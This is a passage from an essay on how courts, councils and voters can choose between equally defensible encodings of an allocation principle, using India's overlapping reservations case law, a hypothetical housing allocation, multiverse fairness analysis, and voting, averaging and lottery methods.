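India reserves a share of government jobs and college places for three historically disadvantaged groups: the Scheduled Castes, the Scheduled Tribes and the Other Backward Classes (OBC). The rest are open to everyone on merit. A member of a reserved group who scores high enough for an open position takes it, which leaves the group's reserved positions for its other members.

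Many states also guarantee women a minimum share of the posts. This guarantee cuts across the others, because women belong to every group. A state can apply it separately to the open posts and to each group's reserved posts. In *Anil Kumar Gupta* (1995), the Supreme Court set out a procedure:

1. Fill the open posts by merit.
2. Fill each group's reserved posts by merit from that group.
3. Count the women selected in each category. If there are too few, remove the necessary number of men and select women in their place.

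The court said that these additional women should be placed in "their respective social reservation categories". This clearly lets an OBC woman take an OBC post, but it is less clear whether she can take an open post that the state has set aside for a woman. High Courts in Rajasthan, Bombay, Uttarakhand and Gujarat held that she could if her marks were good enough. Those in Allahabad and Madhya Pradesh held that the additional women in the open category had to come from outside the reserved groups.

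Suppose there are three posts. Two are open, and one of these must go to a woman. The third is for OBC candidates.

| Candidate | Sex | Group | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Man | None | 95 |
| E | Man | None | 90 |
| F | Man | OBC | 80 |
| G | Woman | OBC | 75 |
| H | Woman | None | 70 |

D and E take the open posts in the first step, and F takes the OBC post in the second. Neither open post has gone to a woman, so a woman must replace E. On the wide reading, the post goes to G, who has the highest mark of any woman. On the narrow reading, G is not eligible because she is OBC, so the post goes to H.

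Under the narrow reading, G would have got the job if she had not belonged to a group that reservations are meant to help. A defender of that reading could answer that G could also compete for the OBC post, while H could compete only for the open ones. If many OBC women score well, the wide reading could leave few of the guaranteed places for women like H.

The Supreme Court considered this question in *Saurav Yadav v State of Uttar Pradesh* (2020), a dispute over police recruitment that had begun in 2013. Sonam Tomar, an OBC woman, had scored about 276.6 marks. The state rejected her but filled open posts with women from outside the reserved groups who had scored as low as 274.8.

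The court adopted the wide reading. Everyone already agreed that members of reserved groups could win ordinary open posts on merit, and the judges saw no reason to apply a different principle to open posts for women. In a separate opinion, Justice Ravindra Bhat stressed that the open category is not a quota for people outside the reserved groups.

The court ordered the state to offer jobs to the OBC women who had scored more than the last woman appointed to an open post. It also let the women already appointed keep their jobs, since they had done nothing wrong. This remedy was considerate, but it depended on the police being able to employ more people. A council with one home could not give it to C and let B keep it.

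*Affirmative Action in India via Vertical, Horizontal, and Overlapping Reservations* (2022), by the economists Tayfun Sönmez and Bumin Yenmez, analyses the 1995 procedure and the 2020 judgment. They show that the old procedure could reject a member of a reserved group in favour of someone with lower marks and no claim to reservation, as happened to Tomar. They attribute a good deal of litigation to this flaw.

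Their own rule first fills the open posts guaranteed to women with the highest-scoring women from any group, then fills the other open posts by merit, and then repeats both steps within each reserved group. In the example, G and D get the open posts and F gets the OBC post.

The order matters even on the wide reading. Suppose E is an OBC man. If officials follow the 1995 steps literally, they give the OBC post to F before E loses his open post to G. E then has no job, although he scored 90 and F scored 80. Under Sönmez and Yenmez's rule, E is still available when officials fill the OBC post, so he gets it.

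They also prove that, as long as women's posts are the only guarantee of this cross-cutting kind, their rule is the only one that meets four requirements:

- No post stays empty if an eligible candidate remains.
- Officials fill as many of the guaranteed women's posts as they can.
- Nobody loses a post to a lower-scoring candidate unless one of the guarantees requires it.
- Members of reserved groups who earn an open post do not use up a reserved one.

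Sönmez and Yenmez find these requirements in the 2020 judgment. The proof shows that judges can sometimes determine an entire allocation rule without writing a formula, if the principles they lay down are precise enough. "Greatest need" is much too vague to determine a rule in this way. The proof does not cover a state that guarantees posts to both women and disabled people, where officials have to decide whether a disabled woman counts towards one guarantee or both.

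### Whether a court can choose between defensible rules

*Ahmad* suggests a general limit on what courts can do. A judge who asks only whether a rule is reasonable can strike down a rule that nobody could defend, but if several rules are defensible, the judge has to leave in place whichever one the authority adopted.

In the housing example, C would challenge the "severity plus years" rule and lose, because the council can give good reasons for it. If the council had chosen the "severity times people" rule, C would have the home, and B would sue and lose for the same reason. The court would uphold opposite results, and the arguments for counting waiting time or household size would not affect either ruling.

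The Indian case looks like a counterexample. Two High Courts had adopted the narrow reading, which had some merit, but the Supreme Court rejected it and told the state which reading to use.

The narrow reading could not have been obviously indefensible, because experienced judges disagreed about it for years. This weakens one way of reconciling the case with the limit, which is to say that the reading was never defensible. The Supreme Court called the reading's results irrational because candidates with better marks could lose to candidates with worse ones. But a rule can favour H for a reason. The quota for OBC candidates, for example, sometimes selects people with lower marks, and the court did not object to that.

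A better explanation is that the court was applying a different standard of review. It was deciding what India's constitutional guarantee of equality and the court's own 1995 procedure required, and a supreme court answers such questions itself instead of asking whether a reasonable state could prefer the narrow reading. The limit therefore applies to review for reasonableness, not to everything courts do.

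This also explains the difference from *Ahmad*. The Lords interpreted the housing statute themselves, rejecting the reading that two lower courts had preferred, and held that it left the ranking within the priority category to councils. The only remaining ground of challenge was irrationality, and the Lords would not choose between rankings. The Indian court did choose, on the principle that people from reserved groups can compete for every open post.

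C's chances therefore depend on finding such a principle. If a statute required the council to consider everyone in a household, C could argue that a formula without household size breaches the statute. C might also be able to show that the formula puts a group protected by discrimination law at a disadvantage. Many courts would then require the council to justify the rule more fully.

There are two drawbacks to letting judges go further and pick the best rule whenever they hear a good argument for it, as some people would like. Judges are independent and have to give reasons, unlike a programmer who fills a gap in the instructions, but a lawsuit usually involves only the authority and the people who lost under its rule. The Arkansas recipients whose hours had risen were not plaintiffs, and the judge had no particular reason to think about them. Courts can also be slower to correct a bad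 choice. An elected council can change its mind the next year, while India's Supreme Court took 25 years to clear up its own procedure.

### The three questions

| | Arkansas and Idaho | Newham and Universal Credit | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a contestant object to the encoding? | In Arkansas, only to how the state adopted it. In Idaho, also to arbitrary results | Yes, but only as unlawful or irrational | Yes, as a misreading of constitutional principle |
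| Can they learn enough to object? | Not from the state's letters, but more once a lawsuit began | Yes, the scheme and the regulations were public | Yes, once applicants could compare marks |
| Can the court change the rule? | It can stop the rule, but the state writes the next one | It can declare the rule unlawful, but the authority writes the next one | Yes, by deciding which reading is correct |

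Unlike the channels described earlier, courts can force an unwilling authority to stop. Australia's government lost many individual robodebt appeals without changing its method, and conceded that the method was unlawful only when one claimant's test case reached the Federal Court in 2019. But most of the successful challengers described here needed free legal help or a lawyer who would represent a whole group, and they waited years.

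## When rival encodings are equally defensible

Even if a court upheld severity plus years as a reasonable rule, C could still feel unfairly treated, because an equally good version of "greatest need" would have given C the home.

### What "equally defensible" means

Two encodings are equally defensible if informed people who accept the principle have heard the case for each, and nobody can show, with reasons the others ought to accept, that either is better. New evidence can change this. If researchers found that each extra year in bad housing does more damage than the last, A would find it harder to argue that waiting should not count.

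The deadlock has three possible explanations, with different consequences. The first is that one encoding is the best, although nobody can show which. In that case the council may be making a mistake and should keep looking for evidence.

Alternatively, the principle may permit several encodings, just as a request to bring a dessert permits a cake or a fruit salad. The council can then pick any of them without making a mistake, and further research won't show that one is more correct than the others.

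Or "greatest need" may be so vague that the question of who needs a home most has no answer, just as there is no answer to whether a tall box or a wide box is bigger until someone defines "bigger". If so, a council that picks a rule is adding to the principle as well as interpreting it, and it needs the authority to do that.

A single dispute can involve more than one of these. For example, the question of how much damp harms a child's lungs has an answer, but the question of how much weight to give a fourth person in the household may not.

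Philosophers call concepts that people go on disputing in this way "essentially contested", a term from Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). People who disagree about whether a picture is a work of art have no shared standard for deciding who is right, as they would if they disagreed about whether it was painted in oils or tempera. Gallie called a concept essentially contested if, among other things, it expresses approval, it has several parts that people weigh differently, and each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept. He thought argument could not settle these disputes, but that people could still have good reasons for their positions.

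"Need" fits this description fairly well. Saying that someone's need is the greatest implies that they should come first, and severity, waiting time and household size are all parts of need. Gallie also required the rivals to share an original example, so that they are talking about the same thing. The applicants have something similar, because all three rules would put first anyone with the worst problem, the longest wait and the largest household. Gallie hoped that continued competition would improve everyone's understanding of the concept, but that does little to help a family if the council is filling the vacancy on Friday.

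John Rawls explained in *Political Liberalism* (1993) why such disagreement need not be anyone's fault. Reasonable people reach different conclusions because of what he called the burdens of judgement. The evidence may be complex, people may agree on what matters but weigh it differently, concepts are vague in hard cases, and experience shapes judgement. Someone who has spent five years in temporary housing will probably consider waiting a greater hardship than someone who has not would.

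Even specialists disagree when they analyse the same data. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) cites a project in which analysts independently reanalysed each of 100 published social science findings at least five times. Only 34% of the reanalyses closely matched the original result, and 26% found no effect or an opposite effect.

Rawls was mainly concerned with disagreements about religion and morality, but his explanation also works for weights in a formula. It shows how A, B and C could disagree while all being honest and well informed, but it does not show that their rules are equally good, since honest people sometimes defend bad rules.

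### Whose result depends on the choice

The council can find out how much the choice matters by running each rule on the same applicants and counting how many results change. If 1,000 people are on the list and 960 would get the same result under all three rules, the choice affects only the other 40, and the council can check who they are.

It can also test each encoding choice separately. Suppose it has to decide whether to add years of waiting, whether to multiply by household size, and whether to exclude anyone with a severity below 7. These three yes-or-no choices make eight possible rules. The table shows who gets the home under each rule.

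| | No threshold | Severity of at least 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity alone | A | A |
| Severity plus years | B | A |
| Severity times people | C | C |
| Severity plus years, times people | C | C |

This is a small multiverse analysis, a method that repeats an analysis under every combination of reasonable choices. Sara Steegen and colleagues introduced it to psychology in 2016, and Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) adapted it to algorithmic fairness in *One Model Many Scores*. They trained models to predict which Americans on low incomes have public health insurance, varying nine design decisions across 61,440 combinations. They scored each combination by how much its rates of correct and mistaken predictions differed between racial groups, from 0 for no difference to 1 for the largest possible.

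The fairness scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1 and had little to do with accuracy. How the developers divided the data between training and testing the model mattered most, though few people would think to challenge it. They could divide it at random or keep the same mix of races or outcomes in both parts. This decision explained about 37% of the variation in fairness, and its interaction with the cutoff for a positive prediction explained another 31%. Someone who saw only the finished model's factors and weights would not have seen how the data was divided.

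The range among defensible designs is probably narrower. Simson and colleagues call some of the options highly questionable, such as dropping small racial groups from the training data, but included them because developers use them. They also studied only one prediction task.

Rewolinski and colleagues propose a method called DECIDE for finding out which choice is responsible for the differences:

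1. Group the rules that are identical except for the choice in question.
2. Measure how much the results vary within each group.
3. Combine those measurements into one figure.

The importance of a choice with *k* options is Λ<sub>*b*</sub>[Φ(*f*(1, *b*), …, *f*(*k*, *b*))], where *b* is one combination of the other choices, *f* is the result, Φ measures how much the results vary, and Λ combines the measurements across every *b*.

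For the housing rules, let Φ be 1 if the home goes to a different applicant and 0 if it doesn't, and let Λ be the average. Each choice has four pairs of rules to compare. Counting household size changes who gets the home in all four, so its importance is 1. Counting years and applying the threshold each change the result in only one pair, so each has an importance of 0.25. A and B's argument about waiting matters only if the council ignores household size and sets no threshold.

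Using the maximum for Λ instead of the average would give all three choices an importance of 1, because each can decide who gets the home in at least one case. A council worried about rare but serious effects might prefer the maximum.

C wins under four of the eight rules, A under three and B under one, but these counts don't show who should get the home. If the council leaves out the threshold, B wins under one rule in four instead of one in eight, although nobody has made a new argument for B. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) points out that there is no "correct" multiverse, and that too many alternatives, or badly justified ones, can hide meaningful effects.

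Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Making Uncertainty Visible* that including many almost identical versions can also mislead, by making a result look more robust than it is. For example, the council could test severity plus years with twenty different weights above 0.75 and announce that B always wins.

Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad distinguished between alternatives that are equivalent, alternatives that are not, and alternatives about which nobody knows enough to say. Only the equivalent ones belong in the same analysis. Non-equivalent alternatives often answer different questions, and *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) warns that their results may then differ only because the question has changed.

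A could make this objection to C's rule, because multiplying severity by the number of people arguably measures how much hardship a home would relieve rather than who is in greatest need. C could answer that a household's need is the combined need of the people in it. The council cannot use the analysis to settle this disagreement, because it has to take a view before it can decide which rules to put in the table.

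Simson and colleagues warn against choosing the combination with the best fairness score without also using ethical judgement. Later, in *Preventing harmful data practices by using participatory input*, Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) asked the public about design decisions through a citizen science platform and used the answers to narrow the options. They want central decisions to be "democratized rather than 'optimized'". This gives more people a say, but they may disagree as much as A, B and C do.

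### The argument that C has no complaint

Suppose the three rules really are equally defensible. One can then argue that C has nothing to complain about:

1. C has a complaint about the rule only if it wrongs C.
2. Disappointing C is not enough to wrong C, because with one home and three applicants any rule disappoints two people.
3. The rule is a defensible encoding of a principle that C accepts.
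4. The rule that C prefers is no more defensible.

If the council switched to C's rule, B would have the same objection, and an objection that applies equally to every available rule is not a reason to change any of them.

This is a good answer to the claim that the council chose the wrong rule. It is weakest if one encoding really is best, because the council may then be wronging C without anyone being able to show it. But B could make the same complaint under C's rule.

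However, the argument covers only the rule's content. A council can also wrong people by how it chooses a rule, and C could object to that in four ways.

**Nobody gave any reasons.** If a programmer added the two columns for convenience, the council never considered the good reasons for counting waiting time, and it has not justified the result to C. The council could fix this without changing the rule by writing down its reasons. This would still help C, because giving reasons commits the council to more than a formula does. For example, if the council says that long waits are a hardship in themselves, it will have to explain why it counts from the date of application and not from the date the trouble began.

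**Nobody with authority made the choice.** Citron raises this objection to policy made by programmers. If several rules are acceptable, whoever the public has authorised to decide should choose between them, even if a software contractor has good judgement. The housing committee could adopt the contractor's rule afterwards, but it should first see the alternatives and who would gain or lose under each.

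Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor, argue that arbitrary criteria become a moral problem when many employers use the same software, or different software trained on the same data, and shut the same person out of a large share of the available jobs. An exclusion that severe needs a justification. An arbitrary criterion cannot provide one, and even a criterion that serves the employer's purposes may not be enough. In their view, a single employer or lender does not wrong an applicant merely by using an arbitrary criterion.

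If ten councils had applicants like these and all used severity plus years, C would lose in all ten. Each council could truthfully call its rule defensible, but this would not explain why C should lose everywhere. If three of them used severity times people instead, C would win in those three. Varying the rules would not create more homes, though, and some people would think it unfair for an applicant's chances to depend on which council they applied to. Creel and Hellman are writing about employers and lenders, who have no general duty to serve applicants' interests. A council has duties to the public, so it may owe C a justification even if no other council uses its rule.

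**The chooser gains from the choice.** Suppose the committee's chair has a brother who has waited nine years for a home, and she casts the deciding vote for severity plus years. Normally, one could check whether the arguments for the rule were better than those against it. When the rules are equally defensible, the arguments cannot explain why she picked this one, so it is more likely that she picked it because of her brother. The committee should vote again without her, even if it ends up with the same rule.

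Companies can do something similar with measures of fairness. Simson and colleagues evaluated each of their models in 28 ways, by changing which groups they compared and which people they included. For about 95% of the models, the model's best and worst scores were at least 0.9 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. A company could report the best score and omit the other 27. Simson and colleagues call this "fairness hacking" and suggest publishing the full set of scores. Some of the 28 evaluations would be hard to defend, so a careful auditor would already reject their scores.

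Each of these objections gives C grounds to ask for a new decision or a better explanation, but not necessarily for a different rule. C can propose a change without having been wronged. People often ask councils to change lawful and reasonable policies, and C can likewise argue for counting household size.

### Whether self-interest discredits an argument

A, B and C each argue for a rule that would give them the home, but that alone does not make their arguments worse. If a fourth person in bad housing should count, it should count no matter who points it out, and someone who lives with three other people may know more about it than the committee does. If the committee ignored everyone who stood to gain from a rule, it would also ignore the people who stood to lose from the alternatives.

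The chair's interest is different because she makes the decision. C can only try to persuade others, who can check the argument and hear from A and B.

A contestant's self-interest is still a good reason to check their factual claims and look for evidence they left out. The committee can also ask C whether a family of six with the same severity should come first next time. If C says no, C was probably not defending a principle about household size.

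A common way to remove self-interest is to imagine choosing a rule without knowing which applicant you will be. In the version associated with the economist John Harsanyi, you have an equal chance of being anyone. But "anyone" could mean any of the three applicants, which gives you a one in three chance of being C, or any of the seven people in their households, which gives you a four in seven chance of being in C's household and makes counting household size much more attractive. The test removes self-interest, but whoever sets it up has already chosen whether to count applicants or household members, which is the choice in dispute.

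### Four accounts of what losing applicants are owed

Political philosophers disagree about what would make it fair for someone to lose under a rule they reasonably oppose.

Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed accountability for reasonableness to deal with limits on health care. They thought fair-minded people could agree on a process even when they could not agree on how to ration treatment. Their process has four conditions:

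- **Publicity:** the decisions and the reasons for them are public.
- **Relevance:** the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting needs with limited resources.
- **Revision and appeals:** people can challenge decisions, and the institution can revise them in light of new evidence or arguments.
- **Regulation:** someone makes sure that the institution meets the other three conditions.

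Under this account, the council would have to explain to A why a year of waiting counts for as much as a grade of severity, and respond to C's argument for counting household size. It would also owe B an explanation if it later changed the rule. All three rules would meet the relevance condition, which would exclude reasons such as a programmer's convenience or a benefit to the chair's brother. Fair-minded people can agree that waiting and household size are both relevant and still disagree about how much each should count.

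In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit bases his theory of contestatory democracy on the idea that people are unfree when someone has the power to interfere in their lives without having to take account of their interests and opinions, even if that person is kind and never uses the power. On his view, citizens must be able to contest decisions effectively, though they do not have to consent to every one. This requires decisions based on reasons that people can dispute, a way for them to speak up, and a forum that gives them a proper hearing.

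For Pettit, C could therefore have a complaint even if the rule is defensible. If the council can ignore C whenever it likes, C depends on its goodwill. So does A, and so does B, whose home is safe only as long as the council wants to keep the rule. C may still lose once all three can get an impartial hearing. In later work, Pettit suggests asking whether people in C's position could put the result down to bad luck rather than to someone else's control over them. This test is hard to apply when the bad luck is a committee's preference for one formula over another.

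Jeremy Waldron is more willing to let a vote settle the matter. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he describes the circumstances of politics, in which people need a common course of action but disagree about what it should be. On his account, majority decision respects them because it gives each person's view the most weight it can have while counting everyone's equally. The losers do not have to pretend they have been persuaded. Waldron opposes letting judges overrule legislatures on questions of rights, partly because judges disagree too and settle their disagreements by voting.

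If elected councillors debated the three rules and voted for severity plus years, Waldron would probably say that C had lost fairly and should campaign to change their minds. A could do the same, and B would have to accept a later vote for a different rule. If a programmer had made the choice instead, all three would have a complaint, because nobody had counted their views or those of their representatives. Even with a vote, large families may always be outnumbered. Waldron accepts that majorities can be tyrannical, but he distinguishes losing a vote from having one's rights at stake. The risk of tyranny is greatest when the people who lose the vote are also the people whose rights are at stake. This would be true of large families if they alone supported counting household size and had a right to a fair chance of a home.

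Chantal Mouffe, whose agonism influenced the design work of Alfrink and colleagues, doubts that any procedure can make the result neutral. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argues that every political settlement excludes other possibilities and depends partly on power. She thinks democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what these mean, and who accept one another's right to fight for their own interpretation.

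On this view, the council should not present severity plus years as what fairness requires. B's side has won for now, and A and C should be free to organise against the rule without being treated as unreasonable. A and C should also treat B as a legitimate opponent, not as someone who took their home. Mouffe explains well why C might resent hearing that an expert process has settled the matter. But her theory gives the council little help in choosing a rule, and people waiting for a home need a rule that stays the same long enough for them to plan.

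### Public reason and legitimacy

Two writers apply ideas like these to algorithms. Reuben Binns, in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018), argues that organisations owe people justifications for automated decisions, and asks what principles those justifications may appeal to. There will always be several reasonable views about whether a system is sound and fair, so an organisation can't just cite its own values. Binns turns to public reason, roughly the idea that universal rules must be justified in terms all reasonable people could accept, whatever their religion or philosophy.

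Public reason would prevent the council from favouring long waits because patience is a religious virtue, or from ignoring household size because councillors disapprove of large families. C's arguments would have to meet the same standard. But each of the three rules can be justified without appeal to anyone's religion or way of life, so public reason gives no basis for choosing between them either.

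Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, asks instead whether people believe that those with power over them exercise it rightfully. A system can work well and still fail this test, as Abiri thinks social media platforms have. He proposes three principles. Integration means making the rules in institutions that people already regard as authoritative. Familiarity means publishing rules and reasons in forms that people recognise and can learn. Contestation means giving people an impartial review, with remedies that can correct both individual results and the rules.

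His practical suggestions would help C more than most appeal systems do. Anyone could petition for a change to the rules, and the institution would have to respond. It would also keep a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes. A could see from the register whether other applicants had objected to the weight on waiting, and B would have some warning that the rule might change.

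However, Abiri's account is about what people believe, and people can accept a rule for bad reasons. He cites a survey in China in which legal form alone, without independent courts or guaranteed rights, made policies as controversial as online censorship seem more legitimate. Signs of fair treatment, such as being heard and treated with respect, had a larger effect. A council could likewise win acceptance for its formula with polite hearings that change nothing. Abiri warns that people will come to see the process as a performance if appeals never change anything. But if C were satisfied with the performance, the council's power would still be legitimate in C's eyes under Abiri's definition.

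## Ways of choosing between rival encodings

The council has to adopt a rule before anyone can move in, whatever it owes C for losing. It could put the three rules to a vote, average them, draw lots, leave the choice to a named body, or adopt one rule for a fixed period and then choose again.

### Voting on the rules

A vote gives everyone an equal say and settles the matter without anyone having to prove that one rule is better. Suppose the three applicants vote, and each ranks the rules by the place they would get. (Second place is worth something, because the runner-up is next in line for another home.)

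| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rule 1, severity alone | Rule 2, severity plus years | Rule 3, severity times people |
| B | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 1 |
| C | Rule 3 | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |

A and C prefer Rule 1 to Rule 2, A and B prefer Rule 2 to Rule 3, and B and C prefer Rule 3 to Rule 1. Whichever rule the council adopts, two of the three voters would prefer the same alternative. This is called a Condorcet cycle. A Borda count, which here gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, ends in a tie at three points each.

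If the council votes on two rules at a time, the order decides the result. If it starts with Rules 1 and 2, Rule 1 wins and then loses to Rule 3. The rule that the chair holds back until the second round always wins, so the chair can give the home to any of the three applicants. Political scientists call this agenda control. Voters can also vote tactically. In this example, A could vote for Rule 2 in the first round. Rule 2 would then win both rounds, and A would come second instead of last.

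A Borda count has a different weakness, which is that adding a near-copy of one rule can change the result. Suppose B's supporters propose a fourth rule in which a year is worth 1.1 grades instead of one. It ranks the applicants exactly as Rule 2 does, and every voter places it just below Rule 2. With three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, Rule 2 gets 6 points, Rule 1 gets 5, Rule 3 gets 4 and the fourth rule gets 3, which breaks the tie in B's favour.

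But cycles need not arise. If three voters ranked three rules at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings would produce one, or about 6%. The economist Duncan Black showed that cycles are impossible when the options lie along a single line and every voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Suppose five councillors want a year of waiting to count for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3 grades. The three who want 1 or less prefer 1 to any higher number, and the three who want 1 or more prefer it to any lower number, so 1, the middle choice, beats every alternative. The councillor who wants 3 gains nothing by pretending to want 10, because the middle choice is still 1.

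Applicants who vote according to their own place in the ranking may not fit this pattern. C comes second if a year is worth less than a third of a grade or more than two grades, and last for values in between, so C would prefer either extreme to the middle. Cycles can also return when councillors must decide on household size at the same time, because their views no longer lie along one line. The council would reduce these problems by asking councillors or residents instead of applicants, and by holding the vote before anyone knows who the applicants are.

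### Averaging the scores

Averaging the scores takes account of the reasons behind all three rules, not just one. But the council can't add up the raw scores, because Rule 3's scores run as high as 28 and would outweigh the others. It first has to put the rules on a common scale. Two obvious ways to do this are to divide each score by the highest score under that rule, or to rescale each rule's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

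| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, divided by top score | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 2.23 |
| B, divided by top score | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 2.10 |
| C, divided by top score | 0.78 | 0.82 | 1.00 | **2.60** |
| A, stretched from 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | **1.50** |
| B, stretched from 0 to 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.16 |
| C, stretched from 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

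C wins by the first method and A by the second. C's 9 under Rule 2 is close to B's 11, so C stays close to B when scores are divided by the top score, whereas stretching turns its 9 into zero because it is the lowest score. Neither method is a mistake, so the compromise also requires a choice of encoding, and A and C would disagree about that choice for the same reason they disagreed about the rules.

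Applicants can also manipulate stretched scores. Suppose X applies, with a severity of 1, no waiting time and a household of one. X scores 1 under every rule, the lowest score each time, and has no chance of getting the home. But adding X raises the other low scores after stretching, and the totals become 2.20 for A, 2.03 for B and 2.55 for C. C could therefore get the home instead of A by persuading a friend with a trivial problem to apply.

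If the council instead averaged the weights councillors asked for, a councillor could pull the result toward their own preference by exaggerating. The five councillors' average is 1.2 grades per year, and it rises to 2.6 if the last one claims to want 10.

Averaging does have the advantage that it can choose an applicant who ranks high under every rule but first under none. Y, a stronger applicant who joins the original three, has a severity of 8, has waited two years and lives in a household of three. Y scores 8 under Rule 1 (second), 10 under Rule 2 (joint second) and 24 under Rule 3 (second). Both methods put Y first, with totals of 2.66 and 1.96. Y has a strong claim on any reading of "greatest need", which is a good reason to choose Y when the council can't decide between the readings.

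### A food charity's collective rule

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) combined voting with people's own scoring rules in a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity. Its volunteers take surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose who received each donation, often based on convenience, and 20% of recipients got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to send more food where need was greater without adding too much driving.

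The researchers built 23 models of what participants thought a fair choice would be: three for staff, eight for recipient organisations, six for volunteers and six for donors. The process went as follows:

1. Participants answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation. The descriptions gave facts such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last donation.
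2. Software worked out from the answers how much weight each participant gave to each fact.
3. Participants who continued also wrote a scoring rule by hand, then chose the version that represented them better. Ten of the 15 who reached this stage chose the software's version.
4. For each new donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. A member of staff sees the top twelve and makes the final choice.

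The way people were asked affected their answers. Lee and colleagues describe a staff member who wrote a rule that prioritised poverty and income, but comparing pairs of options made her think about daily operations and travel time. She kept the version based on her comparisons. One person can evidently find two encodings of fairness reasonable.

All but one of the participants thought that influence should depend on a person's role. On average, they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipients 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Each group divided its votes evenly among its members, so a staff member had about 15 of every 100 votes and a recipient organisation had 3.

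Lee and colleagues then ran the combined rule on 1,760 past donations.

| | Staff's actual choices | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 is equal, 100 means one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of recipients that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

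In a simulation, the combined rule did better on both equity and distance, but the charity had not yet used it. The simulation excluded recipients that were closed or did not take that type of food, but it could not show whether the others would have accepted the food that day. It also could not show that the improvement came from voting. Staff tended to pick recipients they had recently used, so any rule applied to every recipient each time might have spread the food more evenly.

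Participants trusted the rule more because they had helped to build it, though one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. The participants all wanted to favour poorer areas and disagreed mainly about how much. Lee and colleagues had not tested the method on a polarised group, which is closer to the council's situation. The people who eat the food took no part, partly because the charity had no contact details for them. Robertson and Salehi's *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) criticises methods that add up individual preferences, including the one used in this project.

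Lee and colleagues thought manipulation unlikely, because each model contributes to decisions in many unpredictable cases and no participant controls the result. That is convincing for a single donation, but a food pantry with 500 clients could help itself in most cases by giving a high score to organisations of its size. Participants did disagree about whether to favour large or small recipients. A, B and C could manipulate the result even more easily, since they already know their places under each rule.

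### Drawing lots

An equal draw between the three rules gives each applicant one chance in three. Nobody has to compare waiting time with household size, and lobbying or exaggerating can't influence a fair draw.

The best argument for randomising is that losing applicants may still have a claim to the home. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, take this idea from the philosopher John Broome. In his theory, a person has a claim to a good when fairness requires that they get it. A slightly stronger claim does not cancel a weaker one, so it is unfair to give the weaker claimant no chance. A lottery gives everyone with a claim a chance, which Broome considers the next best thing to receiving the good.

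Broome's theory supports a weighted lottery, in which people with stronger claims get better chances. The council could make each applicant's chance proportional to their score, but those chances would depend on which rule the council uses.

| Scores used as weights | A's chance | B's chance | C's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| Rule 2 | 33% | 37% | 30% |
| Rule 3 | 18% | 24% | 57% |

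A weighted lottery therefore doesn't settle the disagreement, but it lowers the stakes. Under Rule 2, for example, C's chance rises from zero to 30%.

The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery sometimes gives the good to the wrong person. If one patient will die without a medicine and another will only lose a finger, it would be very unfair for the second to win. Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery, which gives some places to the people with the strongest claims and draws lots for the rest among people near the cut-off. They tested this on data about unemployed people in Switzerland, imagining a programme for those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year, with room for a quarter of the unemployed. When the places went to the quarter ranked highest by a model, about 63% of those chosen were people the programme was meant for. Drawing lots for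 half the places reduced the programme's success by only 0.8%.

That test had an agreed target, so the researchers could calculate how much randomising worsened the results. The council's three rules set different targets, and a draw that seems to worsen results only slightly under one rule may seem to worsen them a lot under another. Jain and colleagues treat uncertainty about how to define the problem as a further reason to randomise, which is closer to the council's difficulty. They also limit the argument to cases where people compete for something scarce. A court should not draw lots to decide who is guilty, because each defendant is entitled to a decision on their own case.

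A common objection to a lottery is that it abandons reasons. If C asks why B got the home, the council can only answer that B's rule was drawn. This objection is serious if the council draws lots to avoid thinking about household size, but much weaker if it has examined the rules and found good reasons for each. In that case, reasons determined which rules entered the draw, even though they didn't determine a winner.

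Whoever chooses what goes into the draw also has power. If B's supporters enter their near-copy of Rule 2, B's chance rises from one in three to one in two. An official who draws in private can repeat the draw until the name they want comes up, so the council would need to hold the draw in public.

A draw between rules can also exclude a strong applicant. Y would have no chance, because none of the rules puts Y first, even though both averages do. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar problem with Creel and Hellman's suggestion that organisations choose at random among equally good models. There are more than 3.2 million ways to pick 10 people from 25 qualified applicants, but models trained on the same data may produce only a narrow selection of them. If the data make some qualified people look risky, every model may rank them low. Likewise, if all three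 housing rules ignore disability, a draw between them cannot help someone whose need comes mainly from a disability. A draw between applicants could help that person, but the council would have to decide who was needy enough to enter.

### Leaving the choice to a named body

Someone has to decide which rules go on the ballot, how to scale the scores and who may enter the draw, so the council needs a deciding body anyway. It could let that body choose the rule as well. A housing committee can hear from all three applicants, notice that Y loses under every proposed rule, and write a fourth. The committee can also give reasons for its choice, and voters can remove the councillors who appointed it.

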